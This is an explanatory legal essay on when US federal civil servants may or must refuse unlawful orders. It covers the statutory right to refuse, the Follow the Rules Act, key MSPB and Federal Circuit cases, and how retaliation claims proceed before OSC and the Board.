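# Legal duties and protections for civil servants who refuse unlawful orders

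## What the law distinguishes when an official refuses an order

Civil servants must generally follow their superiors' instructions. Many legal systems make an exception for unlawful orders, which would require the recipient to break a statute, regulation or other binding rule. The exceptions vary considerably. A soldier may commit a crime by obeying such an order. An American federal employee may refuse it and then seek protection from dismissal, while a German official must object and, if the objection fails, usually comply.

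Suppose Congress passes a spending law that forbids a department to put any money into a particular grant programme. A political appointee later emails a grants official in that department, telling them to release the programme's next instalment by Friday. Under the Antideficiency Act, no federal officer or employee may "make or authorize" spending beyond the amount available in an appropriation. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals, quoted this rule in a case about furloughed mine-safety staff. Congress has made no money available for this programme, so both the appointee who authorises the payment and the official who makes it would break the Act.

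### Obey, object, resign or refuse

If the official obeys, the money goes out and the person who gave the order gets everything they wanted. Many officials obey out of fear. *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?* (Gotbaum and O'Keefe, 2026) describes Social Security staff who kept giving the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, access to records after a court prohibited it, because they thought they would lose their jobs if they refused.

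The official can also object and then obey. The money still goes out, but the appointee has had a chance to reconsider, and an auditor or a court may later find the written objection on file. The MSPB has long treated this as the normal course for federal employees, under a rule lawyers shorten to "obey now, grieve later". German law has a formal version called remonstration, in which the official objects to the superior and then one level up.

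When an official resigns rather than carry out an order, the order still stands. In February 2025 several Justice Department officials resigned rather than drop a corruption case against the mayor of New York. Another official then signed the order so that nobody would be fired, according to Brookings' *The third option for federal employees faced with illegal orders* (2025). Resigning may draw public attention, and it spares the official from taking part, but it also removes from the agency the person most likely to object next time.

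When an official refuses an order, the appointee can still give it to a colleague or sign the payment personally. Refusal therefore mostly delays the order and makes a second person decide whether to take part. Brian Driscoll, acting director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in early 2025, refused to fire agents whose only offence, according to Brookings, was following an instruction to investigate the rioters of 6 January 2021.

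### Duty, right and protection

If the grants official refuses, the law may require the refusal, allow it, or do neither and only limit how the appointee can retaliate. The phrase "right to refuse" tends to blur these distinctions.

When the law requires an official to refuse an illegal order, obeying it is an offence. Gotbaum and O'Keefe write that the Uniform Code of Military Justice places this duty on American service members. Certifying officers, who vouch that federal payments are lawful, are in a similar position because they must personally repay any unlawful payment they certify.

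A right to refuse, in the strict sense, means that refusal is not an offence. A charge of insubordination fails because there was no valid order to disobey. American common law worked roughly like this. *Civil Servant Suits* (2014), a student note in the Yale Law Journal, recounts that the classic formulation allowed dismissal only for disobeying an order "that a superior officer is authorized to give". Few people ever used the defence. One was a county social worker who challenged his dismissal after refusing to join unannounced eligibility checks on welfare recipients. The county later abandoned the checks. Another was a state trooper whose superiors had given him an order that conflicted with his statutory right to leave for military training. The Oregon courts ordered his department to reinstate him.

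Protection from punishment is weaker, and the provision now called the right to refuse, section 2302(b)(9)(D) of title 5 of the US Code, takes this form. It bars managers from taking or threatening a personnel action (such as a dismissal, reassignment or poor appraisal) because an employee refused "an order that would require the individual to violate a law, rule, or regulation". The Follow the Rules Act of 2017 added the words "rule, or regulation". The provision does not cancel the order, stop the appointee from giving it to another employee, or oblige anyone to refuse. If the appointee fires the grants official anyway, the official can pursue a claim, but Brookings warns that such remedies can take months even in normal times.

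Two agencies handle these claims. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) is an independent investigator and prosecutor. *Our Agency & Mission* describes its main task as protecting federal employees from prohibited personnel practices, which are abuses, such as retaliation, that the law lists and forbids managers to commit. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) is a three-member body that *About MSPB* describes as quasi-judicial. It does not investigate claims, but it decides appeals and can order reinstatement and back pay.

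The protection has gaps that even its advocates can miss. Tracee Mergen, an FBI supervisor in Minneapolis, quit in January 2026 after being instructed to stop investigating the immigration agent who killed Renée Good. Gotbaum and O'Keefe write that she had another option and probably did not know it. But section 2302, as printed in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's bill report, *Follow the Rules Act* (2017), excludes the FBI from its definition of an agency. Mergen could have refused, as Driscoll did, but neither could have relied on this provision afterwards.

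A duty to refuse can also exist without any protection, in which case the official risks a penalty for obeying and the superior's anger for refusing. Maurer (2025), writing on civil-military relations, discusses a "duty to defy" within a limited safe-harbour statute, which protects conduct within stated bounds. The duty and the protection would then come from the same statute.

### Unlawful, manifestly unlawful and unwelcome orders

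An order is manifestly unlawful if an ordinary person in the recipient's position would recognise that it is illegal. If the spending law and the appointee's email both name the grant programme, the grants official can recognise the illegality without a lawyer.

Suppose instead that Congress has barred spending on an activity that makes up a small part of the grantee's work. The payment may well be unlawful, but two competent lawyers could still disagree about it, and an official who must decide by Friday will not have time to find out which of them is right.

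If no law bans the ordered action and the official objects only because they believe the programme wastes money, the order is lawful and the official must carry it out. Federal News Network's *I do solemnly swear* (2021) states the usual position that federal employees must follow lawful orders even when they disagree on policy or ethical grounds.

In practice, it can be hard to tell a doubtful order from an unwelcome one. Richard Figueroa, a customs officer at Kennedy Airport in New York, refused repeated orders to stamp a document and complete certain inspections, and later argued that the agency's policy on the procedure was unclear. In *Richard Figueroa v. Department of Homeland Security* (2016), the Merit Systems Protection Board upheld his 45-day suspension for these refusals, for leaving a shift without signing out, and for disrespect to a supervisor. The Board held that an employee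 with substantial reason to question an instruction must still comply and complain afterwards, except in unusual circumstances where obeying would cause him irreparable harm or place him in clear danger, or where the instruction is "clearly unlawful". Figueroa had not shown that he believed his orders were unlawful.

"Clearly unlawful" comes close to a test of manifest illegality, and it fits awkwardly with section 2302, which protects refusal of any order that would require a violation, whether or not the violation is clear. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform called the original 1989 provision an explicit rejection of the policy of obeying first, yet the Board was still applying that policy 27 years later in Figueroa's case. That decision sets no precedent and predates the 2017 Act by some months. *Civil Servant Suits* had already found tension among the Board's decisions.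 Under one line of cases, employees had no unfettered right to disregard a law merely because they had substantial reason to doubt its validity, while under another they need not obey an order that the agency "is not entitled to have obeyed". The conflict matters a great deal for the grantee with mixed activities, but hardly matters for the payment to the named programme, because a plain violation falls within the Board's exception anyway.

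### The oath of office

Some writers think the oath of office already gives American officials a duty to refuse unlawful orders. The U.S. Code's *Oath of office* (2017) requires everyone except the President who takes up an office in the civil service or uniformed services to swear to "support and defend the Constitution of the United States" and to "well and faithfully discharge the duties of the office". The oath includes no promise to obey the President or any other superior.

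The argument for a duty to refuse starts from the second of those phrases. An office gets its duties from the law, so carrying out an order to break the law cannot be one of them, and an official who does so has not faithfully discharged the office. Brookings concludes that federal employees may refuse such an order and "arguably must", and Gotbaum and O'Keefe repeat the phrase. Colorado Lawyer's *No one is above the law* quotes the Supreme Court's statement in Cooper v. Aaron, a 1958 desegregation case, that no state official "can war against the Constitution without violating his oath to support it". But that case concerned open defiance of the federal courts, which is quite different from a disputed grant.

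The oath's history suggests a narrower duty. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the present wording dates from 1868, when Congress required it of former Confederate soldiers, and an 1884 amendment extended it to all federal officers. In the blog's view, the oath does not oblige employees to oppose constitutional amendments or to take down a questionable Christmas display they come across. By contrast, *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders* (Braver, 2026) derives from the officer's oath a much broader duty to disobey unethical orders even when they are lawful.

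The oath seems to be weak support for an enforceable duty. The section that contains it sets no penalty for obeying an unlawful order and gives no one the authority to decide which orders are unlawful. Military officers swear the same words as civilian officers, so the oath cannot explain why a military officer has a settled duty to disobey unlawful orders when the grants official has only an arguable one. Still, the oath makes clear where an official's loyalty lies, which may matter to someone deciding alone and in a hurry.

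### The official who may be wrong

When the payment falls due, the official has to act on an opinion about its legality because nobody has an authoritative answer yet. As Gotbaum and O'Keefe point out, the MSPB or a military court eventually settles such questions.

Opinions of this kind come from every political direction. In Crane v. Napolitano, which *Civil Servant Suits* examines, ten immigration agents challenged President Obama's policy of not enforcing the immigration laws against certain people who had come to the country as children. The agents believed that statute required them to deport these people, and they feared discipline if they acted on that belief. The Justice Department replied that officials could not act on a "personal opinion about what the law requires". The court dismissed the suit because the agents had to bring employment claims through the channels Congress had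 set up, so it never ruled on whether they could refuse to follow the policy. *Civil Servant Suits* accepts another scholar's analysis that the agents had the law wrong. If that analysis is right, allowing officials to follow their own reading of the law would have let some agents deport people whom a lawful policy spared.

Officials can make mistakes even in applying the Antideficiency Act. In the mine-safety case, Congress had restricted the agency's funds, so the Merit Systems Protection Board had to consider whether complying with the Board's own order would violate the Act. It found no violation because the order did not require spending on the prohibited functions, but a cautious official might easily have concluded otherwise.

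The other consideration behind the comply-first rule, besides the possibility of error, is the harm a refusal may do to the agency and its mission, according to FEDweek, a publication for federal employees. The MSPB once tried weighing both considerations case by case. A Defense Department employee named Pedeleose had received a 30-day suspension for refusing to take part in an internal investigation because he thought it conflicted with one by the inspector general, the department's watchdog. A divided Board sided with him in 2007 but reversed itself two years later. According to *Obey now grieve later rule*, a law firm's note on the second decision, the Board held that an agency need not show any harm from the refusal. The Federal Circuit upheld the suspension in *Pedeleose v. Department of Defense* and described the exceptions to obedience as narrow.

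Letting career officials veto instructions also raises a democratic objection, because they are unelected, while the political appointees who run the departments are chosen by a President whom voters elected. In *Civil Servant Disobedience*, Nou observes that civil servants under the first Trump administration openly defied directives despite strong norms against doing so. She considers the ideal of a "reciprocal hierarchy", in which political appointees consult the staff below them.

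But obeying an order can also do damage that no later ruling can repair. The grantee may have spent the money before any auditor looks at it, and once an agency has released people's private records, nobody can make them private again. The Board's exception for irreparable harm is little help here, because the Figueroa decision words it as harm to the employee. Harm to the public would therefore excuse a refusal only if the order were also clearly unlawful, or if the Board recognised some further unusual circumstance.

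Any rule therefore has to settle who bears the consequences when an official wrongly concludes that an order is unlawful. If the law protects a refusal only where the order was unlawful, officials can be punished for an honest mistake and will probably comply in most doubtful cases. If a reasonable belief is enough, the agency bears the delay, and some officials will refuse when they should not. Robert Vaughn, one of the few scholars to have studied the subject closely, favoured protecting refusals based on a reasonable belief held in good faith. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Follow the Rules Act* (2017) records the same preference, although the text of the provision on refusal does not mention belief.

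The main designs give different answers, and two of them concern software in place of an official.

| Design | Who decides legality | When | Who bears the cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply first, complain later (US) | The superior; a board or court later | Mostly after the act | The public, if the order was unlawful |
| Right to refuse (US federal employees) | The official; then the MSPB | Before the act; again months or years later | The official, if the order was lawful |
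| Liability for unlawful payments (US certifying officers) | The certifying officer | Before the money goes out | The officer, who must repay |
| Duty to disobey (soldiers) | The soldier; then a military court | Before the act; again at trial | The soldier, for obeying or refusing wrongly |
| Remonstration (Germany) | The superior, then the next level up | Before the act | Mostly the state, once the higher level confirms the order |
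| Human review of automated decisions | The reviewer | Before or after the decision takes effect | Mostly the person whom the decision affects |
| Law-following AI (an AI agent that refuses unlawful instructions) | The software, as its developers built it | Before the act | Whoever needed a lawful act that it blocks, or suffers from an unlawful one that it misses |

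## The federal employee's right to refuse

The American right to refuse comes from one clause in a long list of prohibited personnel practices. Section 2302(b)(9)(D) forbids officials with power over personnel decisions to punish an employee or job applicant for "refusing to obey an order that would require the individual to violate a law ...".

Few cases interpret the provision. In 2017 the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform observed that employees had not often invoked it. Part of the reason may be procedural. According to the Federal Circuit's *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017), employees could not bring an individual right of action appeal over a refusal until a 2012 Act allowed it. Such an appeal is an employee's own retaliation case before the MSPB, and the employee must first complain to OSC.

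### What the words demand

The provision covers most of the civil service. Section 2302, as the House committee printed it in 2017, protects people in the competitive service (jobs filled by open competition), the excepted service (jobs filled in other ways) and career posts in the Senior Executive Service. It leaves out confidential or policy-making posts and any post that the President has excluded for good administration. The exclusion must come before the personnel action, so an agency cannot dismiss someone and then reclassify the job to defeat the claim. Covered personnel actions include an order to undergo psychiatric testing and any significant change in duties.

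Section 2302 does not define "order". Strong pressure may count as one, judging by a remark in the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Turner v. Department of Agriculture* (2023). Calvin Turner ran the National Finance Center, a payroll and accounting service funded by fees from other agencies. In April 2017 the centre's finance chief asked him to sign a $5.9 million agreement for services that the centre expected to cost $10.2 million. Turner thought this was illegal because other agencies' money would cover the difference. His supervisor kept urging him to sign so that they could "move past this barrier". The Board noted that the refusal provision could apply to these events, but did not rule on the point because Turner's lawyers had never raised it.

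The words "require the individual to violate" are harder to satisfy. Vaughn Standley, an engineer at the Department of Energy, worked on a satellite sensor that detects nuclear explosions. A 2008 statute required the Secretary of Defense to maintain the country's ability to detect such explosions from space. When Standley's supervisor considered cutting the sensor's funding, Standley objected that this would violate the statute. He later claimed that the department had denied him a fair chance at a director's post because he had disclosed the problem and refused to take part in the plan.

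The Federal Circuit rejected both parts of the claim. The statute placed the duty on the Secretary of Defense, not on Standley's office, and did not require any particular sensor. The court concluded that Standley had a policy dispute with his supervisor. It is also doubtful that he refused anything, since when the supervisor talked of ending the funding, he replied, "Understood. We will stop when you decide."

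Arthur Fisher, a realty officer with the Bureau of Indian Affairs in Oregon, complained that his superiors had told him to stay out of a tribal election that the Interior Department was administering and to defer to the tribe's attorneys. In *Fisher v. Department of the Interior* (2023), the Merit Systems Protection Board found that the statute on such elections did not prohibit an employee from deferring to tribal officials. Fisher would not have violated the statute by standing aside, even if others had then mishandled the election.

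A grants official easily meets this requirement if an appointee orders them to release a forbidden payment, because making the payment is the violation. A colleague who is only told to stay out of the matter probably does not meet it.

### Obey now, grieve later

According to the Federal Circuit's *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016), federal employees had no right before 1989 to refuse their superiors' orders, even if they believed the orders were unlawful. The court applied this rule strictly in its decisions from the 1980s. The court still cites Nagel v. Department of Health and Human Services (1983) for the principle that employees who refuse work because they disagree with a superior generally risk a charge of insubordination. The Federal Circuit (1988) also held that a civilian named Nikolaou had to obey any supervisor, including a military one, even though military law did not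 apply to him.

*Bigelow v. Department of Health and Human Services* (Friedman, J., 1984) upheld the discipline of two employees who had relied on their own view of whether their orders were legal. The court's reason, as the Federal Circuit later quoted it, was that the instruction was not "unlawful on its face" and did not clearly and directly violate any provision. That wording leaves room for an employee to refuse an obviously illegal order, but not a merely questionable one.

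The definition of insubordination left employees a little more room to refuse. In *Phillips v. General Services Administration*, the court defined it as the wilful refusal of an authorised order "which the officer is entitled to have obeyed". This resembles the common-law defence, and it helps an employee only after the agency has brought a charge.

When Congress considered the bill that became the 1989 Act, managers opposed any general right to disobey. The Federal Circuit recounts that the Senior Executives Association wanted employees to obey first in all but life-threatening situations, and that the Federal Managers Association thought a right to refuse would upset the balance between employees and management. The House and Senate compromised on a provision meant to balance citizens' interest in a law-abiding government against management's wish to prevent insubordination. They did not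 record how they expected it to apply in a doubtful case.

Pedeleose's suspension shows that the old rule survived the Act. His office's commander, Colonel Nicole Plourde, ordered him to answer questions in an investigation into rumours that management planned to fire certain employees, and he refused.

*Obey now grieve later rule* reports that the Board first excused Pedeleose in 2007. The majority reasoned that the inquiry concerned only rumours and that the agency had failed to tell him it had coordinated with the inspector general. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, asked the Board to reconsider. In 2009 the Board decided that the new exception was broad enough to defeat the rule. It also found that the inspector general had advised Pedeleose to cooperate.

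The Federal Circuit added that Pedeleose had refused before the investigator could ask any substantive questions, so he could hardly have judged whether her inquiry was legal. It called his position an "unsupported subjective belief". The court did not discuss section 2302(b)(9)(D). Pedeleose had argued that the agency suspended him for his earlier disclosures, and he raised the supposed illegality of the investigation as an excuse for disobeying. His case therefore shows how the old rule applies to an employee who does not rely on the provision, but leaves open how the provision would have applied to him.

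Section 2302's protection for refusing unlawful orders can be reconciled fairly well with the older duty to obey first. The protection overrides that duty when a covered employee refuses an order that would actually have required them to break a statute, rule or regulation. The duty still applies to policy disagreements, to orders the employee only vaguely suspects are unlawful, and to employees whom section 2302 does not cover. It is much less clear which rule governs when an employee has good reasons to think an order is unlawful but turns out to be wrong.

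### MacLean and Rainey

The 1989 provision protected refusals to violate "a law", and for 25 years it was unclear whether that included regulations. The answer came indirectly from a Supreme Court case about disclosures, Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean (2015). The neighbouring paragraph, section 2302(b)(8), protects employees who reveal wrongdoing unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". The Transportation Security Administration argued that an employee's disclosure was not protected because the agency's own regulation prohibited it.

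The Supreme Court disagreed and read "law" to mean a statute. Congress had repeatedly used the phrase "law, rule, or regulation" in section 2302, so the Court reasoned that "law" alone must mean something narrower. It also pointed out that an agency could otherwise defeat the protection by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. The narrow reading helped MacLean because "law" marked an exception to his protection. In the refusal provision, "law" defined the protection itself, so the same reading would narrow it.

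Timothy Rainey was a contracting officer representative in the State Department's Bureau of African Affairs, an official who monitors a contractor's work for the government. In October 2013 his supervisor removed him from that role. Rainey said this was because he had refused an order to tell a contractor to rehire a subcontractor it had dismissed. He believed that obeying would have violated the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs how federal agencies buy goods and services.

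OSC closed its investigation without granting relief, and Rainey went to the Board. An administrative judge accepted jurisdiction and began the hearing, but *MacLean* was decided before the second day. According to the House committee, the judge reversed herself nine days after that decision. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Rainey v. Department of State* (2015), the full Board agreed that the provision covered only orders to do something a statute barred. Rainey's claim failed without a ruling on what his supervisor had told him to do.

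On appeal, Rainey tried to distinguish MacLean because the phrase "law, rule, or regulation" appeared in the same subparagraph as "law" in MacLean's provision, but in a different subparagraph from "a law" in his own. The Federal Circuit was not persuaded, since the terms were eight lines apart in his provision and four in MacLean's. Rainey also suggested that "a law" might be broader than "law, rule, or regulation" and include court orders and informal agency policies. The court answered that Congress could have protected refusals to act "unlawfully" if it had wanted that broader meaning. It thought the word "a" made the provision narrower, because people do not ordinarily call a court order "a law".

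His practical argument was better. A valid regulation binds an official just as a statute does, so it seems odd for protection to depend on whether Congress or an agency wrote the rule. The judges accepted that the argument had some force but said only Congress could change the text. They also thought Congress might have limited the provision deliberately, given how controversial any right to disobey had been.

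### The Follow the Rules Act

Representative Sean Duffy introduced a bill in September 2016, less than four months after the Federal Circuit's decision. The House had already passed it when the Supreme Court declined to review the case in *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Prot. Bd* (2016). The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, but Duffy reintroduced it in January 2017, and the President signed it on 14 June as the Follow the Rules Act. The Act inserted "rule, or regulation" after "law" and deleted a stray "for". The Congressional Budget Office expected few new cases, and estimated that even a 20 per cent rise in whistleblower cases, which it thought unlikely, would cost less than $500,000 a year to handle.

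The Act does not specify whether it applies to earlier refusals. The original bill covered only personnel actions taken after enactment. Jason Chaffetz, who chaired the House committee, had that clause removed because the committee believed the bill merely clarified what Congress had meant in 1989. If the committee was right, the Act would not have changed the law, and people in Rainey's position could have relied on it.

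Fisher had invoked an Interior Department regulation on tribal elections as well as the statute, and he had lost his job in December 2015, when his office closed. The Merit Systems Protection Board applied the Supreme Court's usual test for retroactivity. Under that test, a court first asks whether Congress expressly said what period a new statute covers. If Congress did not, the court asks whether applying the statute to past events would impair existing rights, increase liability for past conduct or attach new duties to completed transactions. If it would, the court presumes that the statute does not apply to those events.

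The Board held that the Act does not apply to events before its enactment. It found no express instruction on retroactivity in the Act. It also found that retroactive application would increase liability, because in 2015 a manager could lawfully punish someone for refusing to break a regulation. The Board rejected the claim that Congress was only clarifying the law. The committee's statement of purpose appeared in a report, not in the statute, and the statute's preamble described a plan to "extend" protections. There had also been no conflict in the case law for Congress to clear up.

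This seems the better reading of the text, although it gives little weight to Chaffetz's amendment. It also leaves unclear how the law applies to employees who refused an order before 14 June 2017 and were punished for it afterwards. The Board's reasoning about liability suggests that the date of the punishment matters most, but its holding refers to "events" in general.

### Rainey's refusal under the present law

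Under the pre-2017 law, Rainey lost because the FAR is a regulation. Today, that would no longer defeat his claim. His other source, a training course on how to do his job, would still not help him, because it is neither a law nor a regulation, and it would be hard to call it a rule. The loss of his duties could count as a significant change in duties, and the poor performance rating he also complained of is a personnel action in its own right.

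Rainey would then have to prove that his supervisor gave the order and that he refused it. The Department of Justice gave a very different account in its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*. It said the State Department had already reprimanded Rainey for threatening contract staff with dismissal, and he had agreed to consult a supervisor before removing any of them. Soon afterwards, he reported an altercation with a contract employee whom the contractor wanted to fire. The supervisor asked for any action to wait. Two days later, Rainey reported that the contractor had dismissed the employee, and the supervisor relieved him of his role. If the Board believed this version, it would conclude that the supervisor acted because of the dismissal, not because of any refusal.

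Even if the Board believed Rainey instead, he would still have to show that obeying would have broken the FAR. The clause he cited provides that a contracting officer representative "has no authority" to direct a contractor to depart from the contract's terms. The Department of Justice argued that Rainey had never explained how telling the contractor to rehire someone would violate the clause.

The argument has some merit, because the answer depends on the contract. An instruction to rehire someone might well conflict with a contract that left staffing entirely to the contractor, but it might be proper if the contract gave the department a say over staff. Rainey could reply that a regulation that denies officials the authority to do something also forbids them to do it, which seems a natural reading. The 2017 Act would have removed the objection that ended his case, but the Board would still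 have had to decide both points and might have decided them against him.

### Whether the employee must be right

An official in Rainey's position could read the contract carefully, take advice, and still wrongly conclude that the order was unlawful. The law protects an employee who makes a disclosure based on such a mistake, as long as the belief was reasonable. A belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably conclude that there was wrongdoing.

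An administrative judge had rejected Turner's claim, partly because agencies expect to revise cost estimates later. The Merit Systems Protection Board reversed that finding. Three knowledgeable witnesses had testified that they would not have signed an agreement like the one in his case because it would violate the Antideficiency Act, and the Board thought their view lent some support to Turner's. It held that his belief was reasonable without deciding whether the agreement would actually have broken the Act. Turner still had to show that his disclosures contributed to the agency's treatment of him, and the Board sent the case back to decide that question.

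The law appears unsettled on whether an employee who refuses an order must be right that it would require a violation, or need only reasonably believe so. The best argument that the employee must be right is the statute's wording. Congress wrote "reasonably believes" into the paragraph on disclosures but left it out of the provision on refusals in the next paragraph. MacLean and Rainey both treated a difference of this kind as deliberate. There is also a sensible reason for a stricter test, because an employee who discloses a suspected violation can still do the work, while one who refuses may stop a lawful programme. In Fisher's case, the Board considered whether the order would have required a violation, not what he could reasonably have believed.

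The best argument against a strict test is that employees must decide before anyone can tell them whether the order is lawful, so the test will also deter refusals of unlawful orders. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs wanted a reasonable belief that an order is unlawful to be enough. In Standley's case, the Federal Circuit considered his disclosure and refusal together and applied the disinterested-observer test without suggesting that the refusal needed anything more.

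Neither source carries much weight. The Senate report accompanied a companion bill, but Congress enacted the House version. The Board's treatment of the House report in Fisher's case suggests that the Board would not use a committee's statement to add words to the statute. The decision in Standley's case is nonprecedential, and the court did not need to decide whether a harder test applied because he failed even the easier one. The argument from the text seems stronger, so an employee deciding whether to refuse would be wise to assume that a reasonable mistake may not be protected.

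An employee can reduce this risk by explaining the objection in writing, since the explanation may be a protected disclosure. But even a protected explanation does not necessarily protect the refusal. In Pedeleose's case, the Federal Circuit assumed that one of his reports to the inspector general was protected. It still upheld his suspension, because the agency had clearly shown that it would have suspended him without the report.

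### Refusals outside the provision

Internal policies are the most obvious gap in this protection. The 2017 Act does not mention the manuals, guidance and training that agencies largely rely on. Some guidance may qualify as a "rule", but an employee who refuses to depart from an ordinary office procedure cannot count on being protected. The employee is much safer if a statute or published regulation contains the same requirement.

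Court orders are a less obvious gap. The Federal Circuit's remarks in Rainey suggest that an order to defy a court would not be an order to violate "a law", and the 2017 amendment added nothing about courts. Social Security staff, for example, kept giving DOGE access to records after a court had prohibited it. If they had refused, they might have had to show that the access also broke a privacy statute or regulation. The Federal Circuit also equated "law" with "statute", which, taken literally, would exclude even orders that violate only the Constitution. Rainey's case did not raise that question, and a later court might well hesitate to accept that result.

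Even when a statute plainly applies, the official and the agency may read it differently. If the grants official refuses to pay the grantee with mixed activities and the Board later accepts the agency's reading, the official's protection depends on whether a reasonable belief that the order was unlawful is enough, which remains unsettled.

The provision does not cover employees of some agencies, whatever the order. Besides the FBI, the text in the House committee's report excludes the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and two agencies that handle satellite intelligence. The President can exclude other bodies whose main work is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, but must do so before the personnel action. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending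 for Congress, is also excluded. Section 2302 usually excludes government corporations too, but its definition of an agency includes them for refusals.

Even a covered employee can lose the provision's protection by not invoking it. In *Duane James Barnes v. Department of Veterans Affairs*, the Board agreed with an administrative judge that it should treat an employee's allegations as a refusal claim. It did not do the same for Turner, whose lawyers represented him throughout and argued only that he had made protected disclosures.

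## How a retaliation claim is decided

Suppose the appointee fires the grants official for refusing to release the forbidden payment. The official can appeal directly to the Merit Systems Protection Board and raise retaliation as a defence, or complain to the Office of Special Counsel and, if the office does not take up the case, bring an individual right of action appeal to the Board. The Board's administrative judges hear both kinds of appeal but consider different questions in each.

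### Choosing a route

Employees can appeal a removal, a demotion or a suspension of more than 14 days directly to the MSPB, according to its annual performance report, *APR for FY 2024* (2025). The Board then reviews both the action and the retaliation claim, so an employee could win without proving retaliation if the agency cannot justify the action. In an individual right of action appeal, the Board considers only whether the agency acted because of protected activity, such as a refusal or a disclosure. Employees can also use this route to challenge milder actions that they cannot appeal directly.

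An employee who takes a dismissal to OSC first normally has a narrower case. The Agriculture Department's inspector general (USDA OIG) warns that the Board then "will not review the merits of the action". A direct appeal therefore looks better for most dismissed officials who have the right to one, but most probationers do not seem to have that right. In fiscal year 2024, judges dismissed 589 of the 622 appeals that probationers brought against their termination, according to MSPB's *Annual Report for FY 2024* (2025).

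The direct route may also become available in fewer cases. Wagner (2026) reported in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* that four new regulations would move several types of adverse action appeal from the Board to the Office of Personnel Management.

Congress set most of the time limits in sections 1214 and 1221 of title 5, which GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* prints in full. The others are in the Board's regulations, which appear in eCFR's *Filing an appeal and responses to appeals* and on FindLaw.

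| Step | What the employee brings | Who decides | Time limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct appeal | The dismissal, with retaliation as a defence | Administrative judge | File within 30 days of the dismissal or of receiving the decision, whichever is later; the agency responds within 20 days of the Board's acknowledgment | Initial decision |
| OSC complaint | An allegation of retaliation | OSC | OSC acknowledges within 15 days and decides within 240 | OSC seeks correction or closes the case |
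| Individual right of action appeal | The same allegation, after OSC | Administrative judge | File within 65 days of OSC's closing notice, or at any time after 120 days if OSC has not said it will seek correction | Initial decision |
| Petition for review | Claimed errors in the initial decision | The Board's members | Decision "as soon as practicable" in retaliation cases | Final decision |
| Court appeal | The Board's final decision | Federal Circuit or, in some retaliation cases, another appeals court | File within 60 days | The court upholds the decision, reverses it or sends it back |

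### What the Office of Special Counsel does

OSC must investigate enough to decide whether there are reasonable grounds to believe retaliation occurred. It gives the employee a named contact, reports on progress after 90 days and then at least every 60 days, and shows the employee its proposed findings at least ten days before closing a case. It can drop a case within 30 days if the employee has already made the same complaint, if it lacks jurisdiction, or if the employee knew of the retaliation at least three years earlier.

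If OSC finds reasonable grounds for the claim and thinks corrective action is needed, it reports to the agency, the Board and the Office of Personnel Management. If the agency does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, OSC can petition the Board. Such petitions seem to be rare, since the MSPB's annual report lists only two decisions in 2024 on corrective actions brought against agencies.

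The grants official can take the claim from OSC to the Board after 120 days, half the time OSC has to decide. An official without a salary may well prefer to do so, although waiting longer might bring an investigator's help. If OSC closes the case, section 1221 bars the Board from considering that decision.

### Getting the claim heard

To get a hearing in an individual right of action appeal, an employee who has already complained to OSC must make "nonfrivolous allegations" that they engaged in protected activity and that it contributed to a personnel action. At this stage, the judge considers whether the claim could succeed if the alleged facts were true.

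The social worker's claim in *Duane James Barnes v. Department of Veterans Affairs* failed at this point. In August 2015 his supervisor twice told him to leave a veteran in a waiting area and attend a weekly staff meeting. Barnes refused because he believed the veteran was suicidal, and he called the supervisor a "fool". He received a verbal warning and a counselling memorandum. He argued that obeying would have broken two regulations on veterans' care, but the law did not yet protect employees who refused to break a regulation, so the judge dismissed his appeal. In a footnote, the judge also doubted that leaving the veteran would have broken either regulation.

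A claim can also spend years at this stage. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes a technology fellow whom the Department of Veterans Affairs hired in 2020 to help shorten waits for disability decisions. He analysed 716,000 claims and reported that the department's AI tool was slowing them by five days on average. The department removed him in July 2021 with a "Fully Successful" rating. The Board dismissed his appeal for lack of jurisdiction. The Federal Circuit reversed that dismissal in September 2026, more than five years after he lost his job, but the ruling gave him only the right to have the Board consider his claim.

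The grants official should find this stage easier, because the spending law, the appointee's email and the written refusal would make the allegation specific. The fellow's case involved disclosures about mismanagement, which required judging how serious the department's error was.

### What each side must prove

The official must then prove, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the refusal was protected and that it was a contributing factor in the dismissal. This means showing that both are more likely than not to be true. The refusal need not have been the main reason for the dismissal.

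Direct evidence of a manager's reasons is often scarce, so section 1221 (also in the GovInfo edition) allows circumstantial evidence. Under the knowledge-and-timing test, the employee can show that the person who took the action knew of the protected activity and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to infer a connection. Knowledge is easier to prove when the employee refused an order, because the superior who gave it will normally know about the refusal. If the appointee fires the grants official within days, the timing is also easy to prove.

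Once the employee has shown a connection, the agency can still win if it proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. This standard is higher than a preponderance of the evidence and requires the judge to reach a firm belief. Section 1221 applies the same rules to direct appeals in which the employee alleges retaliation. Because the judge has to consider what the agency would have done if the employee had not refused, the agency needs a reason for the dismissal other than the refusal, and cannot meet that requirement by relabeling the refusal as insubordination.

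Under the statute, employees can rely on a "disclosure or protected activity", but the agency's defence oddly mentions only a "protected disclosure". Read literally, the defence would not be available to an agency that punished a refusal. That reading seems unlikely to prevail, because it would prevent an agency from dismissing someone for theft if an earlier refusal had played even a small part in the decision.

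Judges assess the defence with the Carr factors, named after a 1999 Federal Circuit decision:

- the strength of the agency's evidence for its action;
- the existence and strength of any motive to retaliate among the officials involved;
- any evidence of how the agency treats similar employees who are not whistleblowers.

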